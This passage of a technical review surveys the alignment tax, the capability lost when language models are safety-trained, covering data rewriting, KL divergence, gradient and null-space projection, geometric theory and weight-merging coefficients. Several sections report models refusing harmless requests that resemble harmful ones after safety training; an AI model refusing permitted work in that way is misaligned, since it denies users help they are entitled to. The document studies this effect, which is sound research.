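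Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts. Afterward, the scores were:

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
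| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting removed 77% of the tax for DirectRefusal, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1, with little or no loss of safety. With DirectRefusal on the 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, it removed about 61%, but the share of safe responses fell from 97.0% to 93.9%. A substantial tax remained in every case, and the smaller model still lost between 9 and 16 points of reasoning accuracy with the rewritten data.

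Some of this loss may come from misplaced refusals, since a model that refuses a mathematics problem may still be able to solve it. After training on the original DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B answered 49.8% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 100%. Xie and colleagues found that the model relied heavily on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". They think these phrases also explain why its answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with its answers before the training.

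Adding more safety data also reduced reasoning accuracy, which fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600. In a second experiment, they kept 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The 16.4% and 29.0% figures seem to describe the same condition, so the exact values are unreliable, but the change in each experiment is much larger than the 12.6-point difference between them.

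Training a model to respond safely may take very little data. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2%. But the models trained on ten examples were clearly less helpful, answering only 30 to 52% of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The comparison did not measure the effect of these small edits on reasoning.

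### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

A more general way to describe unfamiliar training data is by how far it moves the model's output probabilities. In *RL's Razor*, this shift, measured as KL divergence on the new task, predicted forgetting closely in a small image classifier and less closely in language models.

In their language model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers it is given. In the mathematics and chemistry experiments, those answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They then tested the models' other abilities, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left these abilities almost unchanged,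 even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but weakened the other abilities much more. In the chemistry experiment, supervised fine-tuning produced the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Their explanation is that many different sets of outputs can solve a task equally well, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the first two are correct. If we sample from the model and keep only the correct answers, their probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. The KL divergence from the original, with the new probabilities p in front, is

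KL(p‖p₀) = −ln(0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.51

No other always-correct distribution has a lower divergence. A model trained on a teacher that always gives the second answer is also always correct, but its divergence is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct solution under idealized conditions, which neural networks satisfy only approximately.

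The image task made it possible to calculate the set of correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. Both results suggest that the advantage comes from the probabilities the model learns rather than the training algorithm.

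*Retaining by Doing* also found that reinforcement learning, using GRPO, causes less forgetting than supervised training. The supervised training data came from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each training task, the table gives the gain on that task and the average drop on other tests, in percentage points.

| Model | Training task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
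|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

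The disagreement is about KL divergence. The weaker correlation of 0.52 in *Retaining by Doing* comes from two smaller models and was calculated across tasks with very different KL scales. The average divergence was about 17 for general knowledge, 32 for instruction following and 650 for arithmetic. When each task is analyzed separately, the same published results give correlations of about 0.90, 0.75 and 0.90, respectively. Each is based on only six data points, but they suggest that pooling the tasks explains much of the weakness of the overall correlation.

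Most of the remaining relationship between KL divergence and forgetting comes from the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* also fine-tuned models on their own correct answers, collected once before training. This can be compared with fine-tuning on a larger model's answers for two models on three tasks, and in four of the six comparisons, the version with the higher KL divergence forgot less. KL divergence is therefore good for identifying edits that are much too strong but poor for ranking two similar ones.

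### Edit size and unfamiliar data

The clearest evidence that the size of an update affects capability loss comes from weight averaging. Lin and colleagues averaged a model's weights from before and after RLHF, which makes the update smaller without changing its direction or the training data, and the model lost less capability than with the full update.

The rewriting experiments suggest that the training data contributes to capability loss, but they don't separate its effect from that of the edit's size. A model already gives high probability to text in its own words, so training on that text probably changes the weights less. Rewriting may work partly by making the edit smaller. Xie and colleagues measured how similar the model's outputs stayed to the original ones, but not how far its weights moved.

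The researchers also trained s1.1-7B on the rewritten DirectRefusal data with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the original model in compressed form, and at a lower learning rate than before. The model gave safe responses to 98.7% of harmful prompts and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score. Training all the weights on the same data had left reasoning at 48.7%, so the training method accounted for about 10 points even when the text was in the model's own words.

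The same comparison doesn't work on the original data because the QLoRA run there left safety unchanged at 38.3%. It evidently failed to train the behavior, so its high reasoning score doesn't show whether small edits harm reasoning.

Training a model on its own earlier answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, models trained this way forgot less than models trained on a larger model's answers in three of six cases, and more in the other three. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data.

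Collecting new answers from the model before every pass worked much better. Supervised fine-tuning then matched or beat the accuracy reached with the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. This is probably because answers collected once become less typical of the model as training changes it. The same experiments largely rule out two other explanations for the advantage of reinforcement learning. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers the way GRPO does also caused little forgetting.

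Even with fresh data, an edit can reduce a model's other capabilities. The OpenLLaMA experiment collected new answers from the current model in every round, but performance on reading and translation still declined. One difference is that a mathematics reward provides no incentive for further change once the answers are correct, whereas a preference score can keep rewarding it.

Both causes therefore contribute to the capability loss, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in general. A direct test would train the same model separately on original and rewritten safety data, scale both updates to the same length, and compare reasoning at equal levels of safety.

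### Smaller taxes in recent safety training

Several newer methods report much smaller losses than DirectRefusal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, applied six kinds of safety training to reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. STAR-1 is supervised fine-tuning, and the others use reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, in percentage points, with the gain in average safety for the 7-billion-parameter model:

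| Safety training | Capability, 1.5B | Capability, 7B | Capability, 14B | Safety, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.7 | +38.7 |
| TARS | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 | +29.0 |
| Alpha-Align | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.0 | +23.7 |
| PPO | −1.9 | −3.4 | −1.1 | +39.5 |
| GRPO | −1.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +34.6 |
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 | +48.8 |

Reinforcement learning did not reliably avoid the loss of capability. In the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO reduced capability almost as much as training on STAR-1 did. The loss from STAR-1 was far below the 17 points that Xie and colleagues measured with the same dataset in s1.1-7B. The tests and starting models differ, so the size of the loss does not depend on the dataset alone.

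SAVeR² combines several detailed safety rewards with a method that removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with reasoning. The paper describes the loss of capability from safety training as effectively eliminated. This is true of the average scores, but some individual scores fell. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and the 14-billion-parameter model dropped from 67.7% to 64.6% on MMLU. SAVeR² trains on mathematics, coding and general questions alongside the safety data, so gains from that extra training may hide some of the loss.

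The same group applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On a benchmark that scores both the reasoning and the answer, the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of responses whose reasoning correctly identified the risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The model's MMLU score fell slightly, from 86.6% to 85.3%.

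## Edits aimed away from the directions that carry capability

Averaging weights reduces capability loss by making an edit smaller, which usually weakens the intended behavior too. Another approach is to aim the edit away from the directions that matter for knowledge and reasoning. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, one such method reduced the capability loss caused by safety training from 5 or 6 points to less than 2, with almost the same gain in safety. How well this approach works depends on how much the directions that change the behavior overlap with the protected ones, and on whether the protected directions stay the same as the model changes.

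### The alignment tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, treats the overlap as a problem in geometry. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to straight directions in a model's activations at a given layer. Let s be the safety direction and c a capability direction, both of length 1, with an angle φ between them. If training shifts the average activation by Δh, safety and capability change by

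ΔS = s·Δh and ΔC = c·Δh

where positive values are gains. The shift can be at most B long, so B plays the part of edit strength. In RLHF this limit comes from the KL penalty. The largest safety gain available for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC cos φ + sin φ √(B² − ΔC²)

which traces part of an ellipse. If capability must not change at all, ΔC is zero and the formula reduces to

ΔS = B sin φ

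This is half of B at 30°, 0.87B at 60° and the whole of B at 90°.

Young also defines a tax rate, written T here because τ already stands for a task vector:

T = ‖P s‖²

P s is the part of s in the capability subspace, which contains every combination of the capability directions. For a single capability, T is cos²φ, and the safety gain at constant capability is B√(1 − T).

The tax rate is easy to misread because squaring removes the sign. The table compares a shift of length B straight along s with the best shift that leaves capability unchanged:

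| φ | T | Safety gain, straight along s | Capability change, straight along s | Safety gain, capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.75 | B | +0.87B | 0.50B |
| 60° | 0.25 | B | +0.50B | 0.87B |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0 | B |
| 120° | 0.25 | B | −0.50B | 0.87B |
| 150° | 0.75 | B | −0.87B | 0.50B |

Under the formula, the safety and capability directions are identical at φ = 0, so every gain in safety is an equal gain in capability. This contradicts Young's description of angles near zero as the hardest case, in which each gain in safety lowers capability by almost the same amount. Training for safety lowers capability only when φ is above 90°. A high T therefore means that safety and capability are hard to change separately, but it does not show whether they rise together or one falls as the other rises.

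When the angle between s and c is above 90°, the theory shows why turning an edit can be better than shrinking it. At 120°, halving a shift of length B along s gives a safety gain of 0.5B and a capability loss of 0.25B. A shift of only 0.58B at right angles to c gives the same safety gain with no capability loss. At the full length B, accepting a capability loss of 0.1B raises the safety gain from 0.87B to 0.91B.

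The total tax T on several capabilities depends on how much their directions overlap. If two capability directions are at right angles and each has a tax rate of 0.25, T is 0.5 and the safety gain at constant capability is 0.71B. If the two directions are nearly the same, T stays close to 0.25.

Some overlap arises by chance, because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. For m unrelated capabilities with random directions in a space of d dimensions, Young puts the expected contribution to T at m/d. With 100 capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 2.4%, which would lower the attainable safety gain by only about 1%. This part should shrink in wider models unless the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width. The rest comes from real overlap between tasks and would remain at any size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may draw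 on the same skills as manipulation. Measuring the tax rate for each task in models of increasing width would test the prediction, but Young reports no experiments.

Young also argues that preserving a capability can reduce the conflict between two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, when pursuing one raises the capability and pursuing the other lowers it. This is true only of gains measured relative to what each goal can still achieve under the constraint, because adding a constraint can't increase the largest possible absolute gain. Suppose the two goals are at right angles and have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with the capability. With the constraint, the largest equal relative gain rises from 0.71 to 0.82, but the absolute gain stays at 0.71B.

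The assumption of separate straight directions is open to doubt. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the weight directions with the strongest effect on behavior amplified usefulness and harmfulness together, and that harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions. This is evidence against a T of zero, though it leaves room for values between 0 and 1, where turning the edit still helps. (For steering vectors, the angle between two vectors has been a weak guide to side effects.)

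A second problem is Young's definition of a capability direction as the gradient of a capability score, rescaled to length 1. In a well-trained model that gradient is close to zero, so its direction is mostly noise. The theory also leaves out curvature.

### Removing part of each safety update

Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, applies the same idea to weights. It works during training:

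1. Take a small set of examples for each ability to protect. The main experiments use 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set. These reference gradients span the protected subspace.
3. Before each safety update, remove the part of the safety gradient that lies in this subspace.
4. Recompute the reference gradients at regular intervals, because they change as the model does.

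If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected subspace, the third step replaces the safety gradient g with

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

For example, suppose a model has three weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4, 12) and the only reference gradient is (1, 0, 0). The new gradient is (0, 4, 12), which is only 3% shorter. A small step along it leaves the reference loss unchanged to first order, and lowers the safety loss faster than any other direction with this property. The rule removes the first entry whatever its sign, so it also discards any update that would have improved the protected ability.

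Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, or one after the other. They compared OGPSA with averaging the weights from before and after training, mixing in 10,000 general examples, and using LoRA. The table shows unweighted averages over four safety tests and six capability tests for SFT followed by DPO:

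| Training | Qwen safety | Qwen capability | Llama safety | Llama capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| With weight averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |
| With general data | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| With LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 | 80.1 | 32.8 |
| With OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

OGPSA kept almost all of the safety gain and removed 63% of the capability loss in Qwen and 77% in Llama. Weight averaging preserved about as much capability but lost 7 to 11 points of safety. The comparison includes only one averaging ratio, so it doesn't show how averaging trades safety for capability at other ratios.

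At least half of the recovered capability was in instruction following. Qwen's IFEval score was 51.9% without projection and 64.0% with it, and Llama's was 43.3% without and 57.7% with. Knowledge had declined little even without projection, and OGPSA didn't reliably protect it. Qwen's MMLU score was 72.1% without projection and 70.6% with it.

The paper's headline figure, the "average gain", is less informative than these averages. Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA raised it from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% in Llama. But it averages relative changes, so it gives great weight to SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which every version scored below 5%. Llama's score on SimpleQA rose by 3 points, from 0.28% to 3.28%, which counts as a gain of 158 percentage points because the rise is divided by the original score of 1.90%. Without SimpleQA, OGPSA leads by only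 about 1 point in Qwen and trails by about 3 in Llama. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests too.

All four safety tests score a model higher for refusing or resisting harmful requests, but none checks whether it also refuses harmless requests that look similar.

OGPSA's projection adds computation to SFT, but less than mixing in general data does. A run took 1 hour 49 minutes with SFT alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data.

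### Which abilities the reference examples protect

OGPSA can only protect the abilities that its reference gradients represent. Sun and colleagues tested this on Qwen with DPO:

| Reference examples | SimpleQA | IFEval | Helpfulness and honesty (HHH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1.57% | 63.22% | 87.52% |
| Helpful answers only | 1.94% | 62.48% | 88.74% |
| Truthful answers only | 3.17% | 61.74% | 87.54% |
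| Both, averaged into one direction | 3.28% | 61.00% | 89.21% |
| Both, as two directions | 3.35% | 63.40% | 90.68% |

Helpful examples barely improved factual answers, and truthful examples did not improve scores on HHH, a test of choosing helpful, honest and harmless responses. Using both sets as separate directions worked best, although the differences on IFEval were small enough to be noise.

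Protection sometimes extended to abilities that the examples did not cover. When Sun and colleagues replaced both sets with 200 GSM8K problems during SFT, SimpleQA rose from 0.79% to 3.44% and IFEval from 57.3% to 60.6%, even though GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic problems contain almost none of the facts that SimpleQA tests. This may be because the safety data consisted of refusals, and any set of ordinary answers protects the model's tendency to answer. If so, OGPSA partly works by preventing misplaced refusals, and might do less for an edit that damages knowledge in some other way.

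The reference gradients also go out of date. With SFT, recomputing them every 30 steps gave 3.61% on SimpleQA and 63.0% on IFEval, while computing them only once at the start gave 1.02% and 58.0%, barely better than no projection. A run lasted only about 230 steps, so the directions that needed protection must have changed considerably during training.

Curvature is a likely reason. A reference gradient that starts near zero becomes approximately HΔ after training moves the weights by Δ, where H is the Hessian. In the earlier model with two weights and curvatures of 100 and 1, moving each weight by 0.1 gives a gradient of (10, 0.1), which points almost entirely along the weight where movement does the most damage. Recomputing the gradient during training can therefore reveal damage soon after it starts and prevent more of it, while a gradient from the original model may not reveal it.

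### Updates that ordinary text does not activate

Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO) protects a layer's outputs instead of a loss. Since a weight change ΔW shifts that output by ΔW h, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to ensure that

ΔW h = 0

for every input h that comes from general text. The update then has no effect on that text but can still respond to harmful requests.

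Suppose a layer's input has two entries, and general text always produces inputs of the form (h₁, 0). An update that acts only on the second entry doesn't change the layer's output for general text, but it still changes the output for a harmful request with the input (1, 2).

Niu and colleagues run the original model on 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, and record the inputs to each layer. They then find directions in which these inputs are almost always close to zero. During reinforcement learning, they project every safety gradient onto those directions. This replaces the usual KL penalty, which they argue pulls the model back toward its unsafe starting point.

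In the ideal case, this protection doesn't weaken as the edit grows. If ΔW h is exactly zero in every edited layer, so is λΔW h for any λ. The inputs to later layers then stay the same, and so does the model's output. In practice, general text makes some use of nearly every direction, so Niu and colleagues have to set a threshold for what counts as unused. The small effect that remains grows with λ, and the resulting loss should again grow roughly with λ². The guarantee also covers only the sampled inputs.

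Niu and colleagues tested NSPO against eight other methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the most informative comparisons, with unweighted averages over seven safety tests and seven capability tests. DPO-S is DPO trained on safety labels. W-DOOR trains the model to give safe answers and unlearn harmful ones, and BFPO trains on safety and helpfulness preferences together.

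| Method | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, capability | Qwen, harmful answers | Qwen, capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 43.6 | 10.7% | 58.9 |
| DPO-S | 4.3% | 38.9 | 11.3% | 58.5 |
| W-DOOR | 6.3% | 40.8 | 3.8% | 42.5 |
| BFPO | 6.7% | 44.2 | 8.0% | 59.1 |
| NSPO | 3.1% | 43.0 | 3.2% | 59.1 |

NSPO had the lowest average rate of harmful answers in both models and kept overall capability within a point of the original. Its largest loss was 2.9 points, on AlpacaEval with Llama. BFPO preserved capability slightly better but left the models much less safe than NSPO did. NSPO used only 40% of the safety data available to the other methods.

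An ablation suggests that NSPO's projection lets it improve safety while preserving capability. Without either a KL penalty or a projection, the same reinforcement learning algorithm made the models safe but substantially reduced capability. Adding the KL penalty restored most of the capability but lost much of the safety. Niu and colleagues report that NSPO changed the weights more than either alternative, which fits the idea that an edit's direction matters more than its size. However, they infer the size of the changes from t-SNE plots, which distort distances.

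The choice of sample mattered less for NSPO than for OGPSA. Qwen scored 83.2% on GSM8K with a projection built from code alone and 82.9% with one built from mathematics alone. Perhaps the model uses many of the same directions for different kinds of text. But Qwen also lost little general capability under most of the other methods, so this is a weak test of whether NSPO protects abilities outside its sample.

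We can't tell from these results whether OGPSA or NSPO is better, because the two groups used different training algorithms and mostly different tests, although both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the same source of safety data. The closest comparison is between OGPSA and GPM, an older projection method that Sun and colleagues tried with SFT. GPM removed about 25% of Qwen's average capability loss, while OGPSA removed about 62% at a similar level of safety.

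There is weaker evidence that a newer null-space method preserves capability. *DNAlign* (2026) reports that the method more than doubled the average safety reward on two toxicity tests, and that the text stayed about as diverse and coherent as the original model's on six harmless datasets. None of these scores measures whether the model still knows the same facts or can solve the same problems.

### Whether orthogonality lasts

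In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that an update that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions will not stay at right angles to them. They study the reverse of the alignment tax, where ordinary fine-tuning on something like mathematics problems can make a safe model less safe.

A example with two weights, x and y, illustrates their argument. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xy and only y affects safety. At x = y = 0 the loss has no slope along y, so the first step changes only x and looks harmless. As x grows, a slope of −0.2x appears along y, and training begins to change y too. After training for time t, x is about t and y is about 0.1t². If the safety loss is 50y², it is then about 0.5t⁴, which is 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2.

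Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this. Early in training, the safety loss grows at least with the fourth power of training time if three conditions hold:

- safety depends on a few directions in which the loss curves sharply
- the first fine-tuning gradient is nearly at right angles to them
- the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends later updates toward them.

Doubling the training time then multiplies the loss by 16. This could explain why safety sometimes seems to fail suddenly after a period in which nothing happens.

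Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections and similar defenses give only temporary protection. This goes further than the theorem, which describes training without any projection. In the two-weight example, removing the y part of every gradient keeps y at zero throughout training, no matter how the loss curves. Such a projection fails only if the sensitive directions change. They accept that a projection might work if it were updated to follow those changes.

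OGPSA is designed to update its subspace regularly. In its ablation, a fixed subspace lost nearly all of its benefit, as Springer and colleagues would expect, while a regularly updated one kept working to the end of the run. NSPO computes its directions only once, but it may need updating less because, if it succeeds, the inputs used to compute them barely change. Neither group tested much longer training, where small errors would have more time to build up.

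Springer and colleagues tested neither the fourth-power law nor any projection method, so their experiments don't settle the question. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 GSM8K problems raised the harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama. They also calculated how much each finished update overlapped with the safety-sensitive directions. This overlap separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones under full fine-tuning, but it did not clearly predict harmfulness under LoRA.

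It is also unclear how well the argument applies to capability loss. The theorem applies only if the threatened ability depends on a small number of directions. Springer and colleagues cite evidence that safety does, including a finding that removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety but left other capabilities intact. Knowledge and reasoning are probably spread across more directions. If so, they are less likely to collapse suddenly, but a few reference gradients will also cover less of what needs protection.

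The fourth-power law concerns the path training takes, so it doesn't apply to scaling a finished task vector, which moves the model in a straight line. Removing the reference gradients from a finished task vector would eliminate the part of the capability loss that grows in proportion to λ. The part that grows with λ² would remain unless the projection also happened to avoid high-curvature directions.

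## Choosing coefficients for weight edits

Once a researcher has one or more task vectors, the remaining choice is how much of each to apply. With a separate coefficient for each vector, the edited model is

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Researchers set the coefficients for weight edits by testing different values, calculating them from the lengths of the task vectors, or learning them from examples. They design nearly all of these methods to make the merged model good at the tasks the vectors were made from, and few of the methods include tests for damage to its other abilities.

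### Searching on validation data

The simplest method is to build the model at several values of λ, test each version on labeled examples kept out of training (validation data), and keep the best. This optimizes accuracy directly and assumes only that the validation examples resemble the model's eventual use. Zeng, He and colleagues note in *Task Vector Bases* (2025) that many merging methods use one coefficient, tuned this way, for all the task vectors. Tuning a single coefficient may take only 10 or 20 evaluations.

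Tuning a separate coefficient for each of n vectors quickly takes a lot of compute, because a grid with S values per coefficient has Sⁿ combinations. *MetaGPT* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three coefficients in steps of 0.01, which would take a million passes over the data. Steps of 0.1 would reduce that to about 1,000, but five vectors would raise it to 100,000.

*αTransfer* (2026) proposes searching for coefficients on a small model and reusing them on a larger one from the same family, so that each evaluation takes less compute. It assumes that the best coefficients depend mainly on the tasks, not on model size. This could fail if fine-tuning changes the two models by different amounts relative to their size, since the same λ would then make a stronger edit in one than in the other.

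The range of the search also matters. In the normalized merges that Hitit and colleagues tested, the usual values of λ give nearly identical models, so a search over them would have picked one mostly by chance.

A merged model can also score well on average but lose much of its accuracy on some tasks. In *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) merged CLIP image classifiers for 100 tasks using eleven methods. On the worst-affected 20% of tasks, the merged models kept 12 to 39% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

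One way to choose the coefficients is to merge twice. After the first merge, β is measured for each task as the share of validation examples that the fine-tuned model gets right and the merged model gets wrong. The second merge weights each task in proportion to β^γ, where γ is also chosen using the validation data. If three tasks have β values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and γ is 1, their weights are 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

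When 20 tasks were merged by simple addition, reweighting raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 76.0% and the share of accuracy kept on the worst fifth of tasks from 44.0% to 66.9%. With 100 tasks, the gains were only 0.3 and 2.6 points. Reweighting can shift strength between tasks, but it evidently can't fit 100 updates into one model.

### A formula that needs no data

Zhou and colleagues calculate the coefficients from the task vectors alone. They want to minimize the gap between the merged model's loss on each task and the loss of the model fine-tuned for that task, averaged over all tasks. Their derivation rests on four assumptions:

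1. Fine-tuning on task t ends at a minimum of that task's loss, where the slope is zero. The gap then depends only on the curvature and on the displacement from the fine-tuned model to the merged one, hₜ = Σ λₖτₖ − (1 − λₜ)τₜ, with the sum running over the other tasks.
2. The task vectors are orthogonal, so the squared length of the displacement is ‖hₜ‖² = (1 − λₜ)²‖τₜ‖² + Σ λₖ²‖τₖ‖².
3. The model's outputs change linearly with its weights during fine-tuning, and the loss is a squared error. The curvature for task t is then at most a constant times ‖τₜ‖².
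4. One constant, the largest, can stand in for every task.

Together, these give an upper limit on the average gap. The part of it that depends on λₜ is proportional to

‖τₜ‖² [(1 − λₜ)²‖τₜ‖² + λₜ² Σ ‖τₖ‖²]

where the sum again covers the other tasks. The first term shrinks as λₜ approaches 1, because the merged model recovers more of task t. The second grows, because τₜ disturbs the other tasks more. Setting the derivative to zero gives

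λₜ = ‖τₜ‖² / Σ‖τₖ‖²

where the sum now covers all the tasks, including t. (The published proof has 1 − λ² where it needs (1 − λ)², but the final formula is correct.)

For three vectors with lengths 1, 2 and 3, the squared lengths add up to 14, and the formula gives:

| Length of task vector | λ | Length added to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/14 ≈ 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 | 1.93 |

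The longest vector is three times as long as the shortest to begin with, but 27 times as long once the coefficients are applied.

Zhou and colleagues checked two of their assumptions. The cosine similarities between six Llama-2 task vectors were close to zero, and three sampled outputs of a Llama-2 chat model changed almost linearly as λ went from 0 to 1. Three outputs are weak evidence of linearity, and language models are normally trained with cross-entropy loss, not squared error.

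The upper limit is also pessimistic, because it treats every other task's vector as if it pointed in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. If the vectors didn't interfere with one another, the best coefficient for each would be 1. The formula's coefficients always sum to 1, so for vectors of equal length it gives a plain average, which did worse than λ = 0.3 on the eight image tasks discussed earlier.

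In language models, the formula has produced small gains in average scores. Zhou and colleagues used it to merge versions of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned for chat, mathematics and code. The merged model averaged 31.5% across six tests, compared with 30.6% for a plain average of the weights. Its score on GSM8K, a math test, was 45.4% rather than 37.7%, but both coding scores were more than 2 points lower. On the five tests other than GSM8K, the plain average scored higher, at 29.2% to 28.7%. This looks more like a shift toward the mathematics model than a better balance, and that model may have had the longest vector. With Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, the formula beat the next-best method by only 0.2 and 0.1 points.

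For a single edit, the formula always gives λ = 1, so it offers no guidance on how strong that edit should be. The objective compares the edited model only with the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning task, where full strength is best by assumption. To give any other answer, it would need a term for the abilities that the edit might damage. Suppose the full edit lowers the loss on its own task by A and raises the loss on unrelated tasks by C. If both follow parabolas, the quantity to minimize is

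A(1 − λ)² + Cλ²

and the best coefficient is λ = A/(A + C). With A = 0.3 and C = 0.1, that is 0.75. But measuring C takes data, so this version would lose the formula's main advantage.

The preference for long vectors is also questionable, because a vector's length may reflect the learning rate more than the importance of the task. If one vector has length 6 and seven have length 1, the formula gives the long vector a coefficient of 0.84 and each of the others 0.02, so seven of the eight tasks contribute very little. Yoshida and colleagues advise shrinking long vectors. According to Li and colleagues, NAN, another method that needs no data, uses inverse norms of the model's parameters instead. Researchers don't agree on whether larger norms should mean larger or smaller coefficients.

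### Learning coefficients from examples

A third approach treats the coefficients as numbers to train while the task vectors stay fixed. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaMerging*, introduced an influential version that needs examples of each task but no correct answers. It adjusts the coefficients to minimize the entropy of the merged model's predictions,

−Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible answer. Entropy is low when the model is confident. Two answers with probabilities of 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 lower it to 0.33.

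AdaMerging is based on the assumption that a more confident model is usually more accurate. On eight image tasks, Yang and colleagues found that the entropy of a model's predictions, which is lower when the model is more confident, was positively correlated with its loss. Their method can learn one coefficient for each task vector or one for each layer of each task vector. It raised average accuracy from 69.1% with the best shared coefficient to 80.1%, compared with 88.9% for a single model trained on all eight tasks.

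Confidence is a less reliable guide for language models. A model that repeats one word endlessly can have very low entropy, and so can one that gives the same wrong answer to every question. *CABS+* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AdaMerging averaged 39.5% accuracy on six text classification tasks with GPT-2, while ordinary task arithmetic averaged 66.3%.

AdaMerging also needs a lot of memory because it stores every task vector and the intermediate results of each layer to calculate gradients. Zeng and colleagues report that learning coefficients this way for 72 small image models can take more than 200 GB.

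CABS+ prunes the task vectors so that they overlap as little as possible, then searches for the coefficients with CMA-ES, the gradient-free evolutionary method that Tcheng and Zhu used to train robot updates. Each round tries six sets of coefficients between 0.1 and 2, and the search runs for at most 50 rounds, so it needs at most 300 evaluations however many vectors there are.

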